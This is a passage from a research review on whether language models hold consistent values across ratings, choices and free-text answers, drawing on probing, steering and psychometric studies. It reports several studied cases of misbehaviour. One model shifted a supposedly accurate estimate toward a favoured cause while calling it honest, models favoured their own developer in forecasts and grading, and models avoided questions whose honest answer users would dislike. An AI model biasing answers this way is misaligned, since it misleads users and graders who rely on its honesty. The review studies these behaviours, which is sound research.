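*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices without using any text they had written. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The selections differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

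The models then rated all the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but most of the other judges also rated its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues corrected for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was .003 points, excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With them included it was .18 points, although an analysis that let self-preference vary between judges found no significant average effect.

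These models had recognisable habits when they selected story elements, but on average those habits did not make them rate their own selections higher. This is evidence that a model's writing habits do not automatically carry over to its judgements. It does not test values directly, because the models rated quality and did not choose what they would endorse.

Labels clearly affected ratings, however. When Chae and colleagues called a selection "your own", its average rating was about 0.4 points higher than when they attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. STONIC did not include these labels in its prompts, so this effect could have influenced its results only if the models recognised their own answers.

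### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested a different connection between free writing and choice. They had 20 models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two questions and then answer the one they chose.

Wang and colleagues invited each model 20 times to write about anything, in any format or style. An annotating model described 84% of the 400 texts as contemplative, and the most common topics were memory and attention. Llama 3.3 70B then turned such texts into casual questions that might have prompted them. The researchers combined 20 of these "leisure" questions with 180 real questions from Quora, which covered nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They then gave each model 900 pairs of questions from different categories.

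Leisure questions scored highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points. The gap between a model's highest- and lowest-scoring categories was typically over 600 points, which implies that the highest would win about 97% of comparisons between the two.

These scores include a correction for position. Wang and colleagues randomised which question came first and added a constant to the Bradley-Terry model:

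P(first question chosen) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b + c) / 400))

where a and b are the Elo scores of the first and second questions and c is the model's bias towards the first position. For Llama 3.3 70B, c was 483 points, so a question in second place had to be 483 points better to have an even chance. The correction works if the bias is about the same for every pair. Unlike showing each pair in both orders, it does not reveal which particular choices depended on position.

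More capable models also made more coherent choices. In the experiment with questions, the correlation across the 20 models between capability and the share of choices that formed cycles was −.67. But position bias can produce cycles, and this measure did not correct for it. When Wang and colleagues excluded the six models with the strongest bias, the correlation was −.60, and the rank correlation was −.43 and no longer significant. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, the correlation among the 13 less biased models was only −.25 (p = .42).

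Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for predicting what a model will do, but the cause matters in a study of values, because a model that always picks the first option may produce cycles without having conflicting preferences.

The leisure result links what models write to what they later choose to write about, but only for the models as a group. The leisure questions came from the pooled texts of all 20 models, so a model's preference for them does not show that it prefers its own topics to another model's. A language model also wrote the leisure questions, whereas people wrote the others. Testing model-written questions on troubleshooting or relationships would show whether this difference affected the models' choices.

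The continuity may also be limited to writing. When Wang and colleagues gave the models "free time" with a terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often made mathematical visualisations, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. A questionnaire based on these sessions would have contained quite different leisure activities.

A more basic objection is that a model can choose a task for reasons other than its values. Preferring to write about memory rather than repair a spreadsheet doesn't show whether someone values security more than independence. Models may favour reflective questions because they are easy to answer, carry little risk of error or resemble common training text. Having to perform the task makes the choice more than hypothetical, but it doesn't show why the model made it. The study also has no matching condition in which models only stated their choice, so it can't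 show whether having to perform the task made a difference.

A finding more closely related to values is that the models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The estimated effect was −310 Elo points, so a model would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one with little risk of an unwelcome answer. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a hidden form of sycophancy, but it could also come from concern for the user's feelings or a learned habit of avoiding complaints. Comparing the models' written answers to the same questions would help, because a model that values comfort over honesty should also soften the truth when it has to answer.

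### When nobody asks about values

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) look for signs of a model's values in its answers to questions about other things. They define value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer against the user's explicit or implied wishes. To detect it, they change a detail that should not affect the correct answer and compare the model's answers.

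In one task, the user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side benefited the good cause. In one run, where the good cause needed a figure below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then revised its estimate to 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Its summarised reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

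The bias shows that the moral detail affected a numerical answer, but it is weaker evidence that a value carried over from elsewhere, because Betley and colleagues inferred the value from the same behaviour it is meant to explain. The model may also have been trying to please the user. In another run, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning mentioned that the user wanted the donation to go to the good cause.

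Their experiment with leisure activities avoids this circularity. They first asked each model which activities it preferred. In separate conversations, a user who could not decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models more often picked the activities that matched their stated preferences. This remained true when the models had access to a clock that they could have used to randomise.

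Here a stated preference predicted behaviour in a task where it should have had no influence. Some of the preferences also followed general principles, such as avoiding activities that could harm the user. This is better evidence of continuity in values than a model's choice of its own prose, because the later answer contained no text the model might have recognised or found familiar. But it is evidence of a profile particular to the model only if models prefer different activities.

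The bias towards a model's own developer differs more between models. When a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the user mentioned a possible investment in Anthropic than if the user mentioned one in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude models also favoured Anthropic when they estimated the chance that any company would reach artificial general intelligence with language models, and when they advised a user about a job offer. This pattern appeared in both numerical forecasts and written advice, and a habit shared by all models cannot explain it.

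Loyalty to a company is much narrower than a profile of ten values, and Betley and colleagues do not claim that the models pursue it outside their tests. Coding agents showed this loyalty when they graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different model names. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

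## What internal activations can show

GLM-4.7-Flash favoured one response to the divorce case when rating the responses and another when choosing between them, but a single preference inside the model could still have influenced both answers. For example, a preference for security might decide a choice but be outweighed in a rating by a habit of endorsing warm-sounding advice. The answers alone can't rule this out, so some researchers examine activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes as it processes a text.

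### Reading an answer and causing it

The usual tool is a probe, a simple model that predicts something from activations. Most probes are linear:

prediction = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations at one layer, w gives each activation a weight, and b is a constant. To build a probe for ratings, a researcher records activations while a model rates a few thousand responses, finds the weights that best predict the ratings, and tests them on new responses. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the predicted rating.

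A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not use that information. Suppose a model's answers usually favour security when a situation mentions a weapon. Its activations will reflect the mention of a weapon, so a probe could use that to predict the answer even if another feature of the situation caused it.

To test for a causal effect, researchers change the activations while the model is running, which they call steering:

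new x = x + αw

where α sets the size and sign of the change. If adding the direction makes security choices more common and subtracting it makes them rarer, the direction can influence the choice. It still might not be what produces the model's answers when nobody interferes.

### STONIC's hidden-state audit

Chetvergov and colleagues recorded activations while their models rated, chose and wrote. They compressed each set of activations to 256 numbers and trained linear probes on 3,111 of the 5,144 situations. They used another 992 to select the layer and other settings, and tested the final probes on the remaining 1,041. Some probes used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and others used the average over the whole answer.

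| What the probe predicts | Measure | Before the answer | After the answer | Transfer between banks, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Rank correlation | .813 | .874 | +.773 |
| Choices | Balanced accuracy | .725 | .772 | −.121 |
| Value scores of free answers | Rank correlation | .248 | .314 | +.263 |

The before and after columns show medians for instruction-tuned models, and the last column also includes base models. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for the two possible outcomes, so guessing gives .5. Balanced accuracy and rank correlation are different measures, so the .725 for choices does not mean that choices are harder to predict than ratings.

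Answers are easier to predict from activations recorded after the model has answered because those activations contain the answer. For example, once a model has written "very much like me", a probe can get the rating from those words. The layers that worked best support this explanation. The best layer for predicting ratings was typically 94% of the way through the network before the answer, but after the answer it was typically the first layer, where activations still depend heavily on the individual words.

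Only the earlier activations can show what the model represented before it answered, and even these may reveal little about its values. The model computes the first word of its answer from the activations at the last prompt token, and STONIC's six rating phrases begin with five different words. A probe on those activations could therefore get most of its information about the rating by detecting which word the model is about to write. The .813 result shows that the rating was largely determined before the model answered, but it doesn't show what determined it.

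Free answers are harder to predict because the model still has a whole text to write. The probe's target is also noisy, since the main scorer often detected no value in an answer. The probe's modest success may come partly from the topic of the situation.

To measure transfer, Chetvergov and colleagues trained a probe on one bank of situations, tested it on another, and subtracted the score expected with shuffled labels. Using activations from before the model answered, the resulting scores were +.665 for ratings, +.170 for free answers and −.079 for choices. The ratings score is high, but every bank uses the same six phrases, which makes transfer easy.

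On choices, the probes scored .121 below the shuffled baseline, which puts their balanced accuracy at about .38 if that baseline was close to .5. The difference was negative in all 22 configurations with data, so random error is unlikely to explain it. The probes probably learned features that predict one choice in one bank and the opposite choice in another. For instance, responses that mention a rule might usually be chosen in one bank and rejected in another.

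This does not imply that the models' values reverse between banks. Ratings predicted choices in every bank, and a model can choose consistently even if no single linear probe works in all of them. A different kind of probe, or one trained on uncompressed activations, might find something the choices have in common.

Chetvergov and colleagues compared banks with each other and base models with their instruction-tuned versions, but they did not train a probe on one interface and test it on another. Their audit therefore can't show whether a model's ratings and free answers depend on the same representation.

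### A preference direction without fixed preferences

Mazeika and colleagues estimated the average utility and variance of each outcome from forced choices, then trained linear probes to predict both from the model's activations. The probes predicted choices better in larger models, where they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The activations for an outcome therefore contain much of the information needed to predict how the model will choose between it and others.

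A probe might predict a model's preferences just by learning that outcomes about saving lives usually beat outcomes about gifts, without detecting any evaluation by the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, estimated each task's utility from the choices, and trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict it. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at .87 for Gemma and .94 for Qwen. On topics left out of training entirely, the correlations were still .83 and .87.

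A control probe, trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model, predicted the utilities less well than the original probe did. The embedding model represents what a task is about but plays no part in the choice. Task content, as that model represents it, therefore does not account for all of the original probe's success.

Steering gave stronger evidence. Gilg and colleagues added the direction to Gemma's activations on the tokens of one task and subtracted it on the tokens of the other. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about .01 to .99 as the steering went from most strongly against that task to most strongly in its favour. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

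They then told Gemma to play an evil character, whose task preferences correlated at −.15 with those of the ordinary assistant. But when they applied the probe trained on the assistant to the evil character's activations, its predictions correlated at +.24 with that character's preferences. Steering along the assistant's direction also controlled the choices of the evil character and of others that Gemma played.

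The direction seems to represent how favourable a task is to whichever character the model is playing. Two characters can share this representation of "good" but apply it to different things and give very different answers, so a shared representation does not show that they have the same values. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a set of preferences independent of the character.

Steering with the direction had a different effect on free text. It seemed to make the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian, but it did not measurably change how evil the ordinary assistant was. A direction that exaggerates the model's current role could shift both choices and text without representing any particular value.

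### From questionnaire to text, and back

Other researchers look for directions in a model's activations that represent particular traits or values. One such direction, a persona vector, is usually the average activation over responses that show a trait minus the average over responses that do not. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comparing the activations at the last prompt token with this vector can predict how strongly the response will show the trait. Because the vector is both derived from generated text and used to predict it, this does not show that the vector also predicts ratings or choices.

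Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. They then put the model's descriptions of these characters into new prompts, recorded the activations and used the questionnaire ratings to find a direction for each trait. Steering along the extraversion direction changed which five of ten statements the model said fit it best, but hardly changed its answers to open questions, such as one about a difficult decision. When the prompt included a description of an extroverted character, steering no longer affected the choice of statements.

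This would be expected if the direction affected self-descriptions but little else, though the missing effect on text is weak evidence for that. Frising and Balcells judged the open answers by inspection, without a numerical score, and some of their questions, such as one about the primary colours, left little room for personality. Five of the ten statements also came from the original questionnaire, so picking them is close to rating them.

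*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) derives directions for the ten Schwartz values from free text. The researchers collected responses to 26,334 user queries and had GPT-4o-mini label whether each response expressed a given value. For each value, they subtracted the average activations for responses that did not express it from the average for responses that did. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along these directions. In English, the average PVQ rating for the target value rose by 1.86 points on the six-point scale. When the model answered the questionnaire in its own words, the score GPT-4o gave its answers for the target value rose by 1.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Steering also strengthened the target value in written answers to dilemmas.

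This is good evidence that some representations affect both ratings and text. The increase was 37% of the available range for ratings and 10% for text, but the two scales are not equivalent. Han and colleagues had also selected the layer that worked best on questionnaire ratings. They used GPT-4o-mini both to label the original texts and to judge the dilemma answers, which could inflate the agreement, although they checked the judge against other models.

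They also found that steering can change more than values. They made a second set of directions from responses to prompts that told the model to prioritise a value. These prompted directions differed from the ordinary ones in a similar way for all ten values, and steering along the average difference made models follow instructions more readily, even in translation. The researchers then removed the overlap between each prompted direction and the ordinary one. The remaining part of the prompted direction raised questionnaire ratings by 1.31 points, while the remaining part of the ordinary direction raised them by only .23. In the written questionnaire answers, the two effects were about equal (.52 and .57). A researcher who tested only ratings could therefore mistake greater compliance for a stronger value.

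In a benchmark that measures power-seeking and violations, steering towards power raised both scores, while steering towards benevolence lowered both. A greater general willingness to follow instructions would not produce these opposite effects, so it does not explain every result.

A direction may also represent the subject of a text instead of a preference. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using abstract descriptions of ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity. The probes also detected these values in stories and in written reasons for decisions, but a model can represent courage as the subject of a story without favouring courage.

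Steering along the same directions also shifted the models' choices between two actions, which is better evidence of a link to preference. It did not change their judgements of whether an abstract description concerned a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be stable anchors in the model, but these judgements may have been harder to shift because most of them were already nearly certain. The stories and choices did not have this problem, because Zhang and colleagues had excluded those on which the model was nearly certain before steering.

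*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) reports activation directions for 12 Chinese social values. On examples not used to find them, these directions distinguished choices that favoured a value from choices that favoured a competing one with an average accuracy of .84. They could also be used to steer the model on other benchmarks with different task formats. These results make it less likely that the directions represent only the wording of one dataset, but they do not show that the directions determine the model's own priorities.

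### A direction that works in all three interfaces

A stronger test is whether a direction found with one interface also predicts the model's answers in the others. Researchers could find a direction for security from a model's ratings in half of the situations, using activations from before it answers. In the other half, that direction should predict which choices favour security and how strongly the free answers support it. It should also predict these better than a text-embedding model does, because otherwise the subject of the situation could explain the result.

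The researchers would then steer along the direction without adjusting it for each interface. Adding it should make both choices and free answers favour security more, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Schwartz's theory also predicts that neighbouring values such as conformity should tend to rise with security, while opposing ones such as self-direction fall. The unwanted effects matter as much as the intended ones:

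| Result of adding the security direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only ratings change | The direction represents a self-description or a habit of rating |
| Ratings rise for every value | The model has become more agreeable |
| Free answers sound more cautious but recommend the same actions | The tone has changed |
| Choices and free answers both favour security, with no general change in tone or compliance | One representation can influence several interfaces |

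To distinguish these explanations, some items should pair security with blunt language and a competing value with friendly language. A more agreeable model would tend to pick the friendly option, while a model that values security more would pick the blunt one. Adding random directions of the same size to the activations would show how much any disturbance changes the answers.

Even the last result in the table would not fully establish value identity. Every model might have a security direction that affects all three interfaces, just as every model can write about security. The hypothesis also requires each model's unaltered activations to predict its own distinctive profile in every interface. Activations are not directly comparable across models, so researchers would have to compare the predicted profiles. The test also requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot run it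 on closed frontier models.

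## A test that could tell the accounts apart

Researchers can test value identity without seeing inside a closed model by comparing its answers with those of other models. They need a precise claim before they collect data. For example, they could claim that each model's ranking of the ten Schwartz values differs from the average ranking across all tested models in its own way, and that the same differences appear in its ratings, choices and free answers, whichever scorer is used. They should also record in advance which results would count against the claim, because almost any set of correlations can look like partial support afterwards.

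*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) comes close to such a test. Hung used five methods to ask eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. The models chose between outcomes, predicted their own choices, named exchange rates, and did two versions of a task in which collecting points brought a growing penalty. One version gave the size of the penalty in numbers and the other in words.

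Before the run, Hung predicted that all five methods would correlate positively with one another. Two of the ten correlations were negative, and both involved the version with verbal grades, for which he had written some of the wording. He cannot rule out that this scale ran backwards, but that seems unlikely because it correlated at .86 with the version in numbers. Because the prediction was on record, he had to report the negative correlations as a failure and could not quietly reverse the scale.

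A small pilot helps to avoid rules that no model can satisfy, such as STONIC's rule on coverage.

### Collecting the answers

Researchers should present each situation to every model as a rating, a choice and a free-answer prompt, each in a new conversation. An earlier rating in the same conversation may lead the model to choose the response that matches it. To compare two interfaces, such as ratings and choices, researchers should use ratings from one half of the situations and choices from the other half, then swap the halves. Otherwise both profiles depend on the same scored responses, as they did in STONIC. A profile that belongs to the model should carry over from one half to the other.

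To measure reliability within an interface, researchers need several paraphrases of each prompt, both orders of the options and, at a temperature above zero, a few repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends that all versions of a prompt keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. For example, "Which response do you endorse?" could count as a paraphrase of "Which response would you endorse?", but "Which response would most people endorse?" changes the task because it is about other people's views.

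Each choice should appear both with and without a neutral option, to show what that option changes. Researchers should keep neutral answers in the data as ties. In Hung's study, Claude Opus 4.8 answered exactly zero to every exchange-rate question that yielded a score. His main analysis needed a complete set of varying scores, so he dropped Claude and two Llama-based models that had other gaps. But identical answers may indicate indifference, and discarding them removes evidence for one of the five accounts.

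Several unrelated scorers should read all the free answers and all the prewritten responses, and people should label a sample of both. How often people agree with each other is a realistic target for the scorers. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), 12 annotators read 1,000 short Russian texts and picked the most prominent of the ten Schwartz values in each. Two annotators independently picked the same value 62.4% of the time (kappa .582), so a scorer that matches a person about that often on similar texts does as well as a second person would.

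A scorer's internal consistency can't replace this check. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no scores, was .5223 for the model's marks on 180 answers and .5231 for the correct marks. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.72%, Zhu moved the coefficient from .01 to .68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality. A high alpha for a value scorer could likewise mean only that the texts differ a lot.

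If money is short, adding judges to score the responses may help more than adding prompts. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one prompt. Keeping three judges but using five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. These figures are for an average safety score, so a study of values would need its own pilot.

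### Checking that answers respond to the stakes

A model can answer consistently while ignoring the content of the question. Economists have a similar problem when they ask people what cleaner rivers are worth to them, because they have no market price to compare with the answers. They therefore check whether the answers change when they should. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied these checks to six models. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy. The policy came with an annual tax for five years, set at amounts from $20 to $3,000.

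A model should recommend the policy less often as the tax rises. For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 of its first-round answers, including those where the tax was $3,000. At that tax, GPT-4o mini still recommended a yes vote 87% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell to 0% and GPT-5.6 Terra to 8%. A model should also not value a policy less when it covers more. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued improvements to a whole region less than the same improvements to just the local watershed inside it.

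Haiku's answers were also inconsistent between formats. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax for a household earning $100,000, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had recommended that a household earning less pay $3,000. A habit of answering "yes" could explain this, but Alexander and Kling cannot tell whether it does because they have not yet swapped the order of "yes" and "no".

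A test of values can use the same idea. Researchers would raise the stakes for one value in steps and keep the rest of the situation fixed. For security, they might raise the risk of injury from slight to serious. Ratings, choices and free answers should then favour security more often, or at least as often as before.

Passing these checks shows only that a model's answers are coherent. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every one that Alexander and Kling could score, yet their valuations were about four and six times the human averages. Alexander and Kling also list two questions that matter for values but that they did not test: whether a prompt might reward a model for telling users what they want to hear, and whether a model might answer differently when it believes someone will act on its choice.

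### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to check whether different methods measure the same traits. It is a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. Here the traits are values, the methods are interfaces, and each correlation is calculated across models. The matrix below uses invented data for two values, two interfaces and 30 models. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

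| | Benevolence, ratings | Security, ratings | Benevolence, choices | Security, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, ratings | (.90) | | | |
| Security, ratings | .55 | (.85) | | |
| Benevolence, choices | .60 | .20 | (.80) | |
| Security, choices | .15 | .40 | .30 | (.75) |

Each value should correlate with itself across interfaces, and more strongly than it correlates with other values across interfaces. The correlations are .60 for benevolence and .40 for security, both higher than the .20 and .15 between different values in different interfaces.

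The hardest requirement is that correlations for the same value across interfaces exceed the correlations between different values in the same interface (.55 and .30). Benevolence meets this requirement, but security does not, because a model's security rating correlates more strongly with its benevolence rating than with its security choices. Unreliability does not explain the failure, since the usual correction for it raises the correlation for security across interfaces to .50 but also raises the correlation between the two values in the ratings to .63.

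Centring each model's scores can change the matrix considerably. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression assessment, centred scores by subtracting each participant's average. This lowered the mean correlation for the same symptom across methods from .738 to .620. The mean correlation between different symptoms within a method fell much further, from .309 to −.069.

Part of such a drop is arithmetic. Centred scores must add up to zero, so if k values vary equally, the average correlation between them within an interface is

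−1 / (k − 1)

or −.11 for ten values. Centring therefore makes the hardest requirement easier to pass, and researchers should report the matrix both ways.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used such matrices to study roles assigned to models. Four open-weight models, including GLM-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B, played 75 fictional characters and public figures. In each role, a model filled in a questionnaire on six narrow personality traits, chose between actions in 30 scenarios and wrote answers that another model scored. The study described the personas to each model in five ways, which produced 20 matrices and 360 tests.

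| Requirement for the same trait across methods | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Correlation significantly above zero | 99% |
| Higher than for different traits across methods | 79% |
| Higher than for different traits within a method | 71% |
| All of these | 68% |

The average correlation for the same trait across methods was .73. Two traits, respectfulness and emotional volatility, passed every test. Creative imagination met the hardest requirement in only 18% of its tests, so much of its agreement across methods may come from habits that affect several traits at once. On two other sets of personas, drawn from ordinary users' chatbot conversations, 75% and 63% of tests passed all the requirements.

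This is good evidence that a model can maintain an assigned character across formats, but weak evidence about its default values. The prompt described the persona in every format, so the questionnaire answers and the choices had a common source outside the model, which a model answering as itself lacks. Questionnaires and behaviour correlated at .92 on average when the description stated the persona's traits outright, and at .74 when it contained only samples of the persona's speech. The correlations were also calculated across 75 well-documented characters and public figures, who may differ more from one another than assistants from different developers do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all three profiles of a persona come from the same model, which could inflate the agreement between them.

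Assigned personas would still be useful as a control. Researchers could give models known value profiles and run the whole test on them. If the test missed those profiles, its failure to find one in a model's default answers would be weak evidence that the model has none.

### Distinctive profiles

The matrix compares models on one value at a time, so an order of values that all models share cannot affect it. For example, adding two points to every model's benevolence score leaves each correlation unchanged. Most studies of language models instead correlate the ten values within one model, where a shared order can produce nearly all of the agreement. In 2008, the psychologist Michael Furr distinguished how closely a profile resembles the average person's from how well it shows what is distinctive about an individual.

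This invented example centres each score by subtracting the average for a larger group of models that includes X and Y. For simplicity, the average is the same in both interfaces.

| Value | Average | X, ratings | X, choices | Y, ratings | Y, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Self-direction | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Security | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conformity | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
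| Achievement | −3 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| Power | −5 | −5 | −5 | −6 | −6 |

Ratings and choices correlate at .95 in X and .97 in Y. A study that tested only one of these models would probably report that the model has a stable set of values.

Subtracting the average changes the result. X rates self-direction one point below average and security one point above, but its choices do the reverse. After the subtraction, X's rating and choice profiles have a correlation of exactly 0, and so do Y's. To find out whether the profiles identify a model, researchers can compare each model's ratings with every model's choices.

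| Distinctive profile from ratings | Correlation with X's choices | Correlation with Y's choices |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | .50 |
| Y | .50 | 0 |

Each model's ratings match the other model's choices better than its own. The matching score is the average correlation with a model's own profile minus the average correlation with other models' profiles. The score here is −.50, but value identity predicts a clearly positive score for every pair of interfaces.

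The test needs many more than two models. With only X and Y, each model's distinctive profile would be its difference from their average, so the two profiles would be exact opposites. Researchers can test the matching score by shuffling which choice profile belongs to which model and recalculating the score. Two models allow only two arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below .50, whereas five models allow 120 arrangements and a p-value as low as .008.

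Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could match each of their 75 personas to its own questionnaire profile. The best-fitting profile was the right one 15% of the time when they used the persona's scenario choices and 10% when they used its written answers, compared with 1.3% for guessing. The profiles therefore contain some information specific to the persona, but in most cases another persona's profile fitted better. The same could happen with models, so a study should report how often it identifies the right model as well as whether it beats chance.

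Distinctive profiles are also less reliable than raw ones. Suppose 90% of the variation in a set of scores comes from the order that all models share, 5% from real differences between models and 5% from noise. The raw profile has a reliability of .95, but subtracting the shared order leaves equal parts real difference and noise, so the reliability falls to .50. If this is true of both interfaces, the measured distinctive profiles should correlate at only about .50 even when the true ones are identical. Researchers must therefore calculate the ceiling from the reliability of the distinctive profiles, because using the raw figure would make real agreement look like a failure.

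### Dividing up the variation

Correlations compare two interfaces at a time. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, handles interfaces, scorers and prompts together by estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from each. For centred value scores, a simple version is

score = average for that value in that interface + (model × value) + (model × value × interface) + (model × value × scorer) + (model × value × prompt) + noise

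The model × value term is the part of a model's distinctive profile that stays the same however researchers measure it. The next three terms are the parts that change with the interface, the scorer or the wording. With V for the variance of a term, the share that counts as identity is

identity share = V(model × value) / [V(model × value) + V(model × value × interface) + V(model × value × scorer) + V(model × value × prompt)]

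A share of 1 means that each model has the same distinctive profile in all conditions, and a share of 0 means that nothing distinctive about a model carries over from one method to another. The formula excludes noise because noise affects how precisely researchers can measure the profile, not whether the profile changes. Researchers can test for if-then dispositions by adding a term for the kind of situation.

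The test must measure each combination of conditions more than once to separate interactions from noise. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses models, prompt templates and answer formats but has only one observation for each combination, so it cannot separate the most complex interaction from random error. *Machine individuality* (2026) uses repeated ratings of words to separate what all models agree on, each model's general lean, its idiosyncratic ratings of particular words, and noise. But it uses a single interface, so those idiosyncratic ratings may be specific to that interface.

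Hung's study varied the method while holding the models and outcomes fixed. Five models had complete data: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Source of variation | Share of total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% | An order shared by all models and methods |
| Method × outcome | 29.7% | A shift with the method that the models share |
| Model × outcome | 2.7% | A model's own profile, the same in every method |
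| Model × method × outcome | 18.6% | A model's own profile, different in each method |
| Repeats | 31.1% | Noise |

From the unrounded figures, the equivalent of the identity share is .0279 / (.0279 + .1963), or 12.4%. Even a perfectly stable model would not reach 100% in this design, because the methods differ in precision. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies in which each model had one profile underlying all five methods. The share averaged about 72% in these simulations and fell below about 64% in only 5% of them, so the observed 12.4% is far lower than stable models would be expected to produce.

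The largest component apart from noise is the shift that the models share. The constructed-preference account predicts such a shift, but a method that measures some outcomes badly would also produce one. Hung used only one wording for each method, so the interactions also include effects of wording. Gemini answered "zero" to 96% of the exchange-rate questions, and Hung then rescaled its few other answers to the same spread as the other models' answers, which could magnify noise. This problem does not explain the overall result, because dropping any one method or model left the identity share between about 7% and 22%. However, none of the five methods used ratings or free answers, and the outcomes were not Schwartz values.

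The same variances give the reliability of a model's profile when researchers average over several methods and repeats:

reliability = V(model × outcome) / [V(model × outcome) + V(model × method × outcome) / methods + V(noise) / (methods × repeats)]

With five methods and five repeats, reliability is .35. Doubling the repeats raises it only to .38, while doubling the methods raises it to .52. Hung estimates that reaching .80 would take about 38 methods. This estimate assumes that new methods would differ from one another as much as his five do, although some of those overlap heavily. For example, forced choices and predictions of those choices correlated at .99 on the average profile of all eight models.

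The average also hides differences between outcomes. Hung found a reliability of .89 across methods for whether a model would accept human oversight, but detected none for weight deletion, memory and two other outcomes. A model could likewise have a stable position on one value but not on the other nine. Researchers should report each value separately before rejecting the whole profile.

Five models are very few for this kind of analysis. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also tested five models, on four safety benchmarks in four software set-ups. It estimated a reliability of .251 for differences between the models, with a 95% interval from 0 to .879, which is consistent with both no stable differences and very reliable ones.

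### Ten values and too few models

A test of a single model has little statistical power if it compares only ten values. A rank correlation must reach about .65 to pass the usual 5% threshold. If a model's true correlation between ratings and free answers were .50, a study would detect it only about 30% of the time, so most models with a moderately stable profile would look as if they had none. With Schwartz's 19 narrower values, the threshold falls to about .46, but neighbouring values overlap, so they add less information than independent values would.

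Adding models helps more. If ratings and free answers are unrelated, the rank correlation for ten values has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/3. The average over 20 independent models has a standard deviation of .075, so an average of about .15 would pass the threshold. Related models provide less independent evidence, so a study should count several versions from one developer as a cluster.

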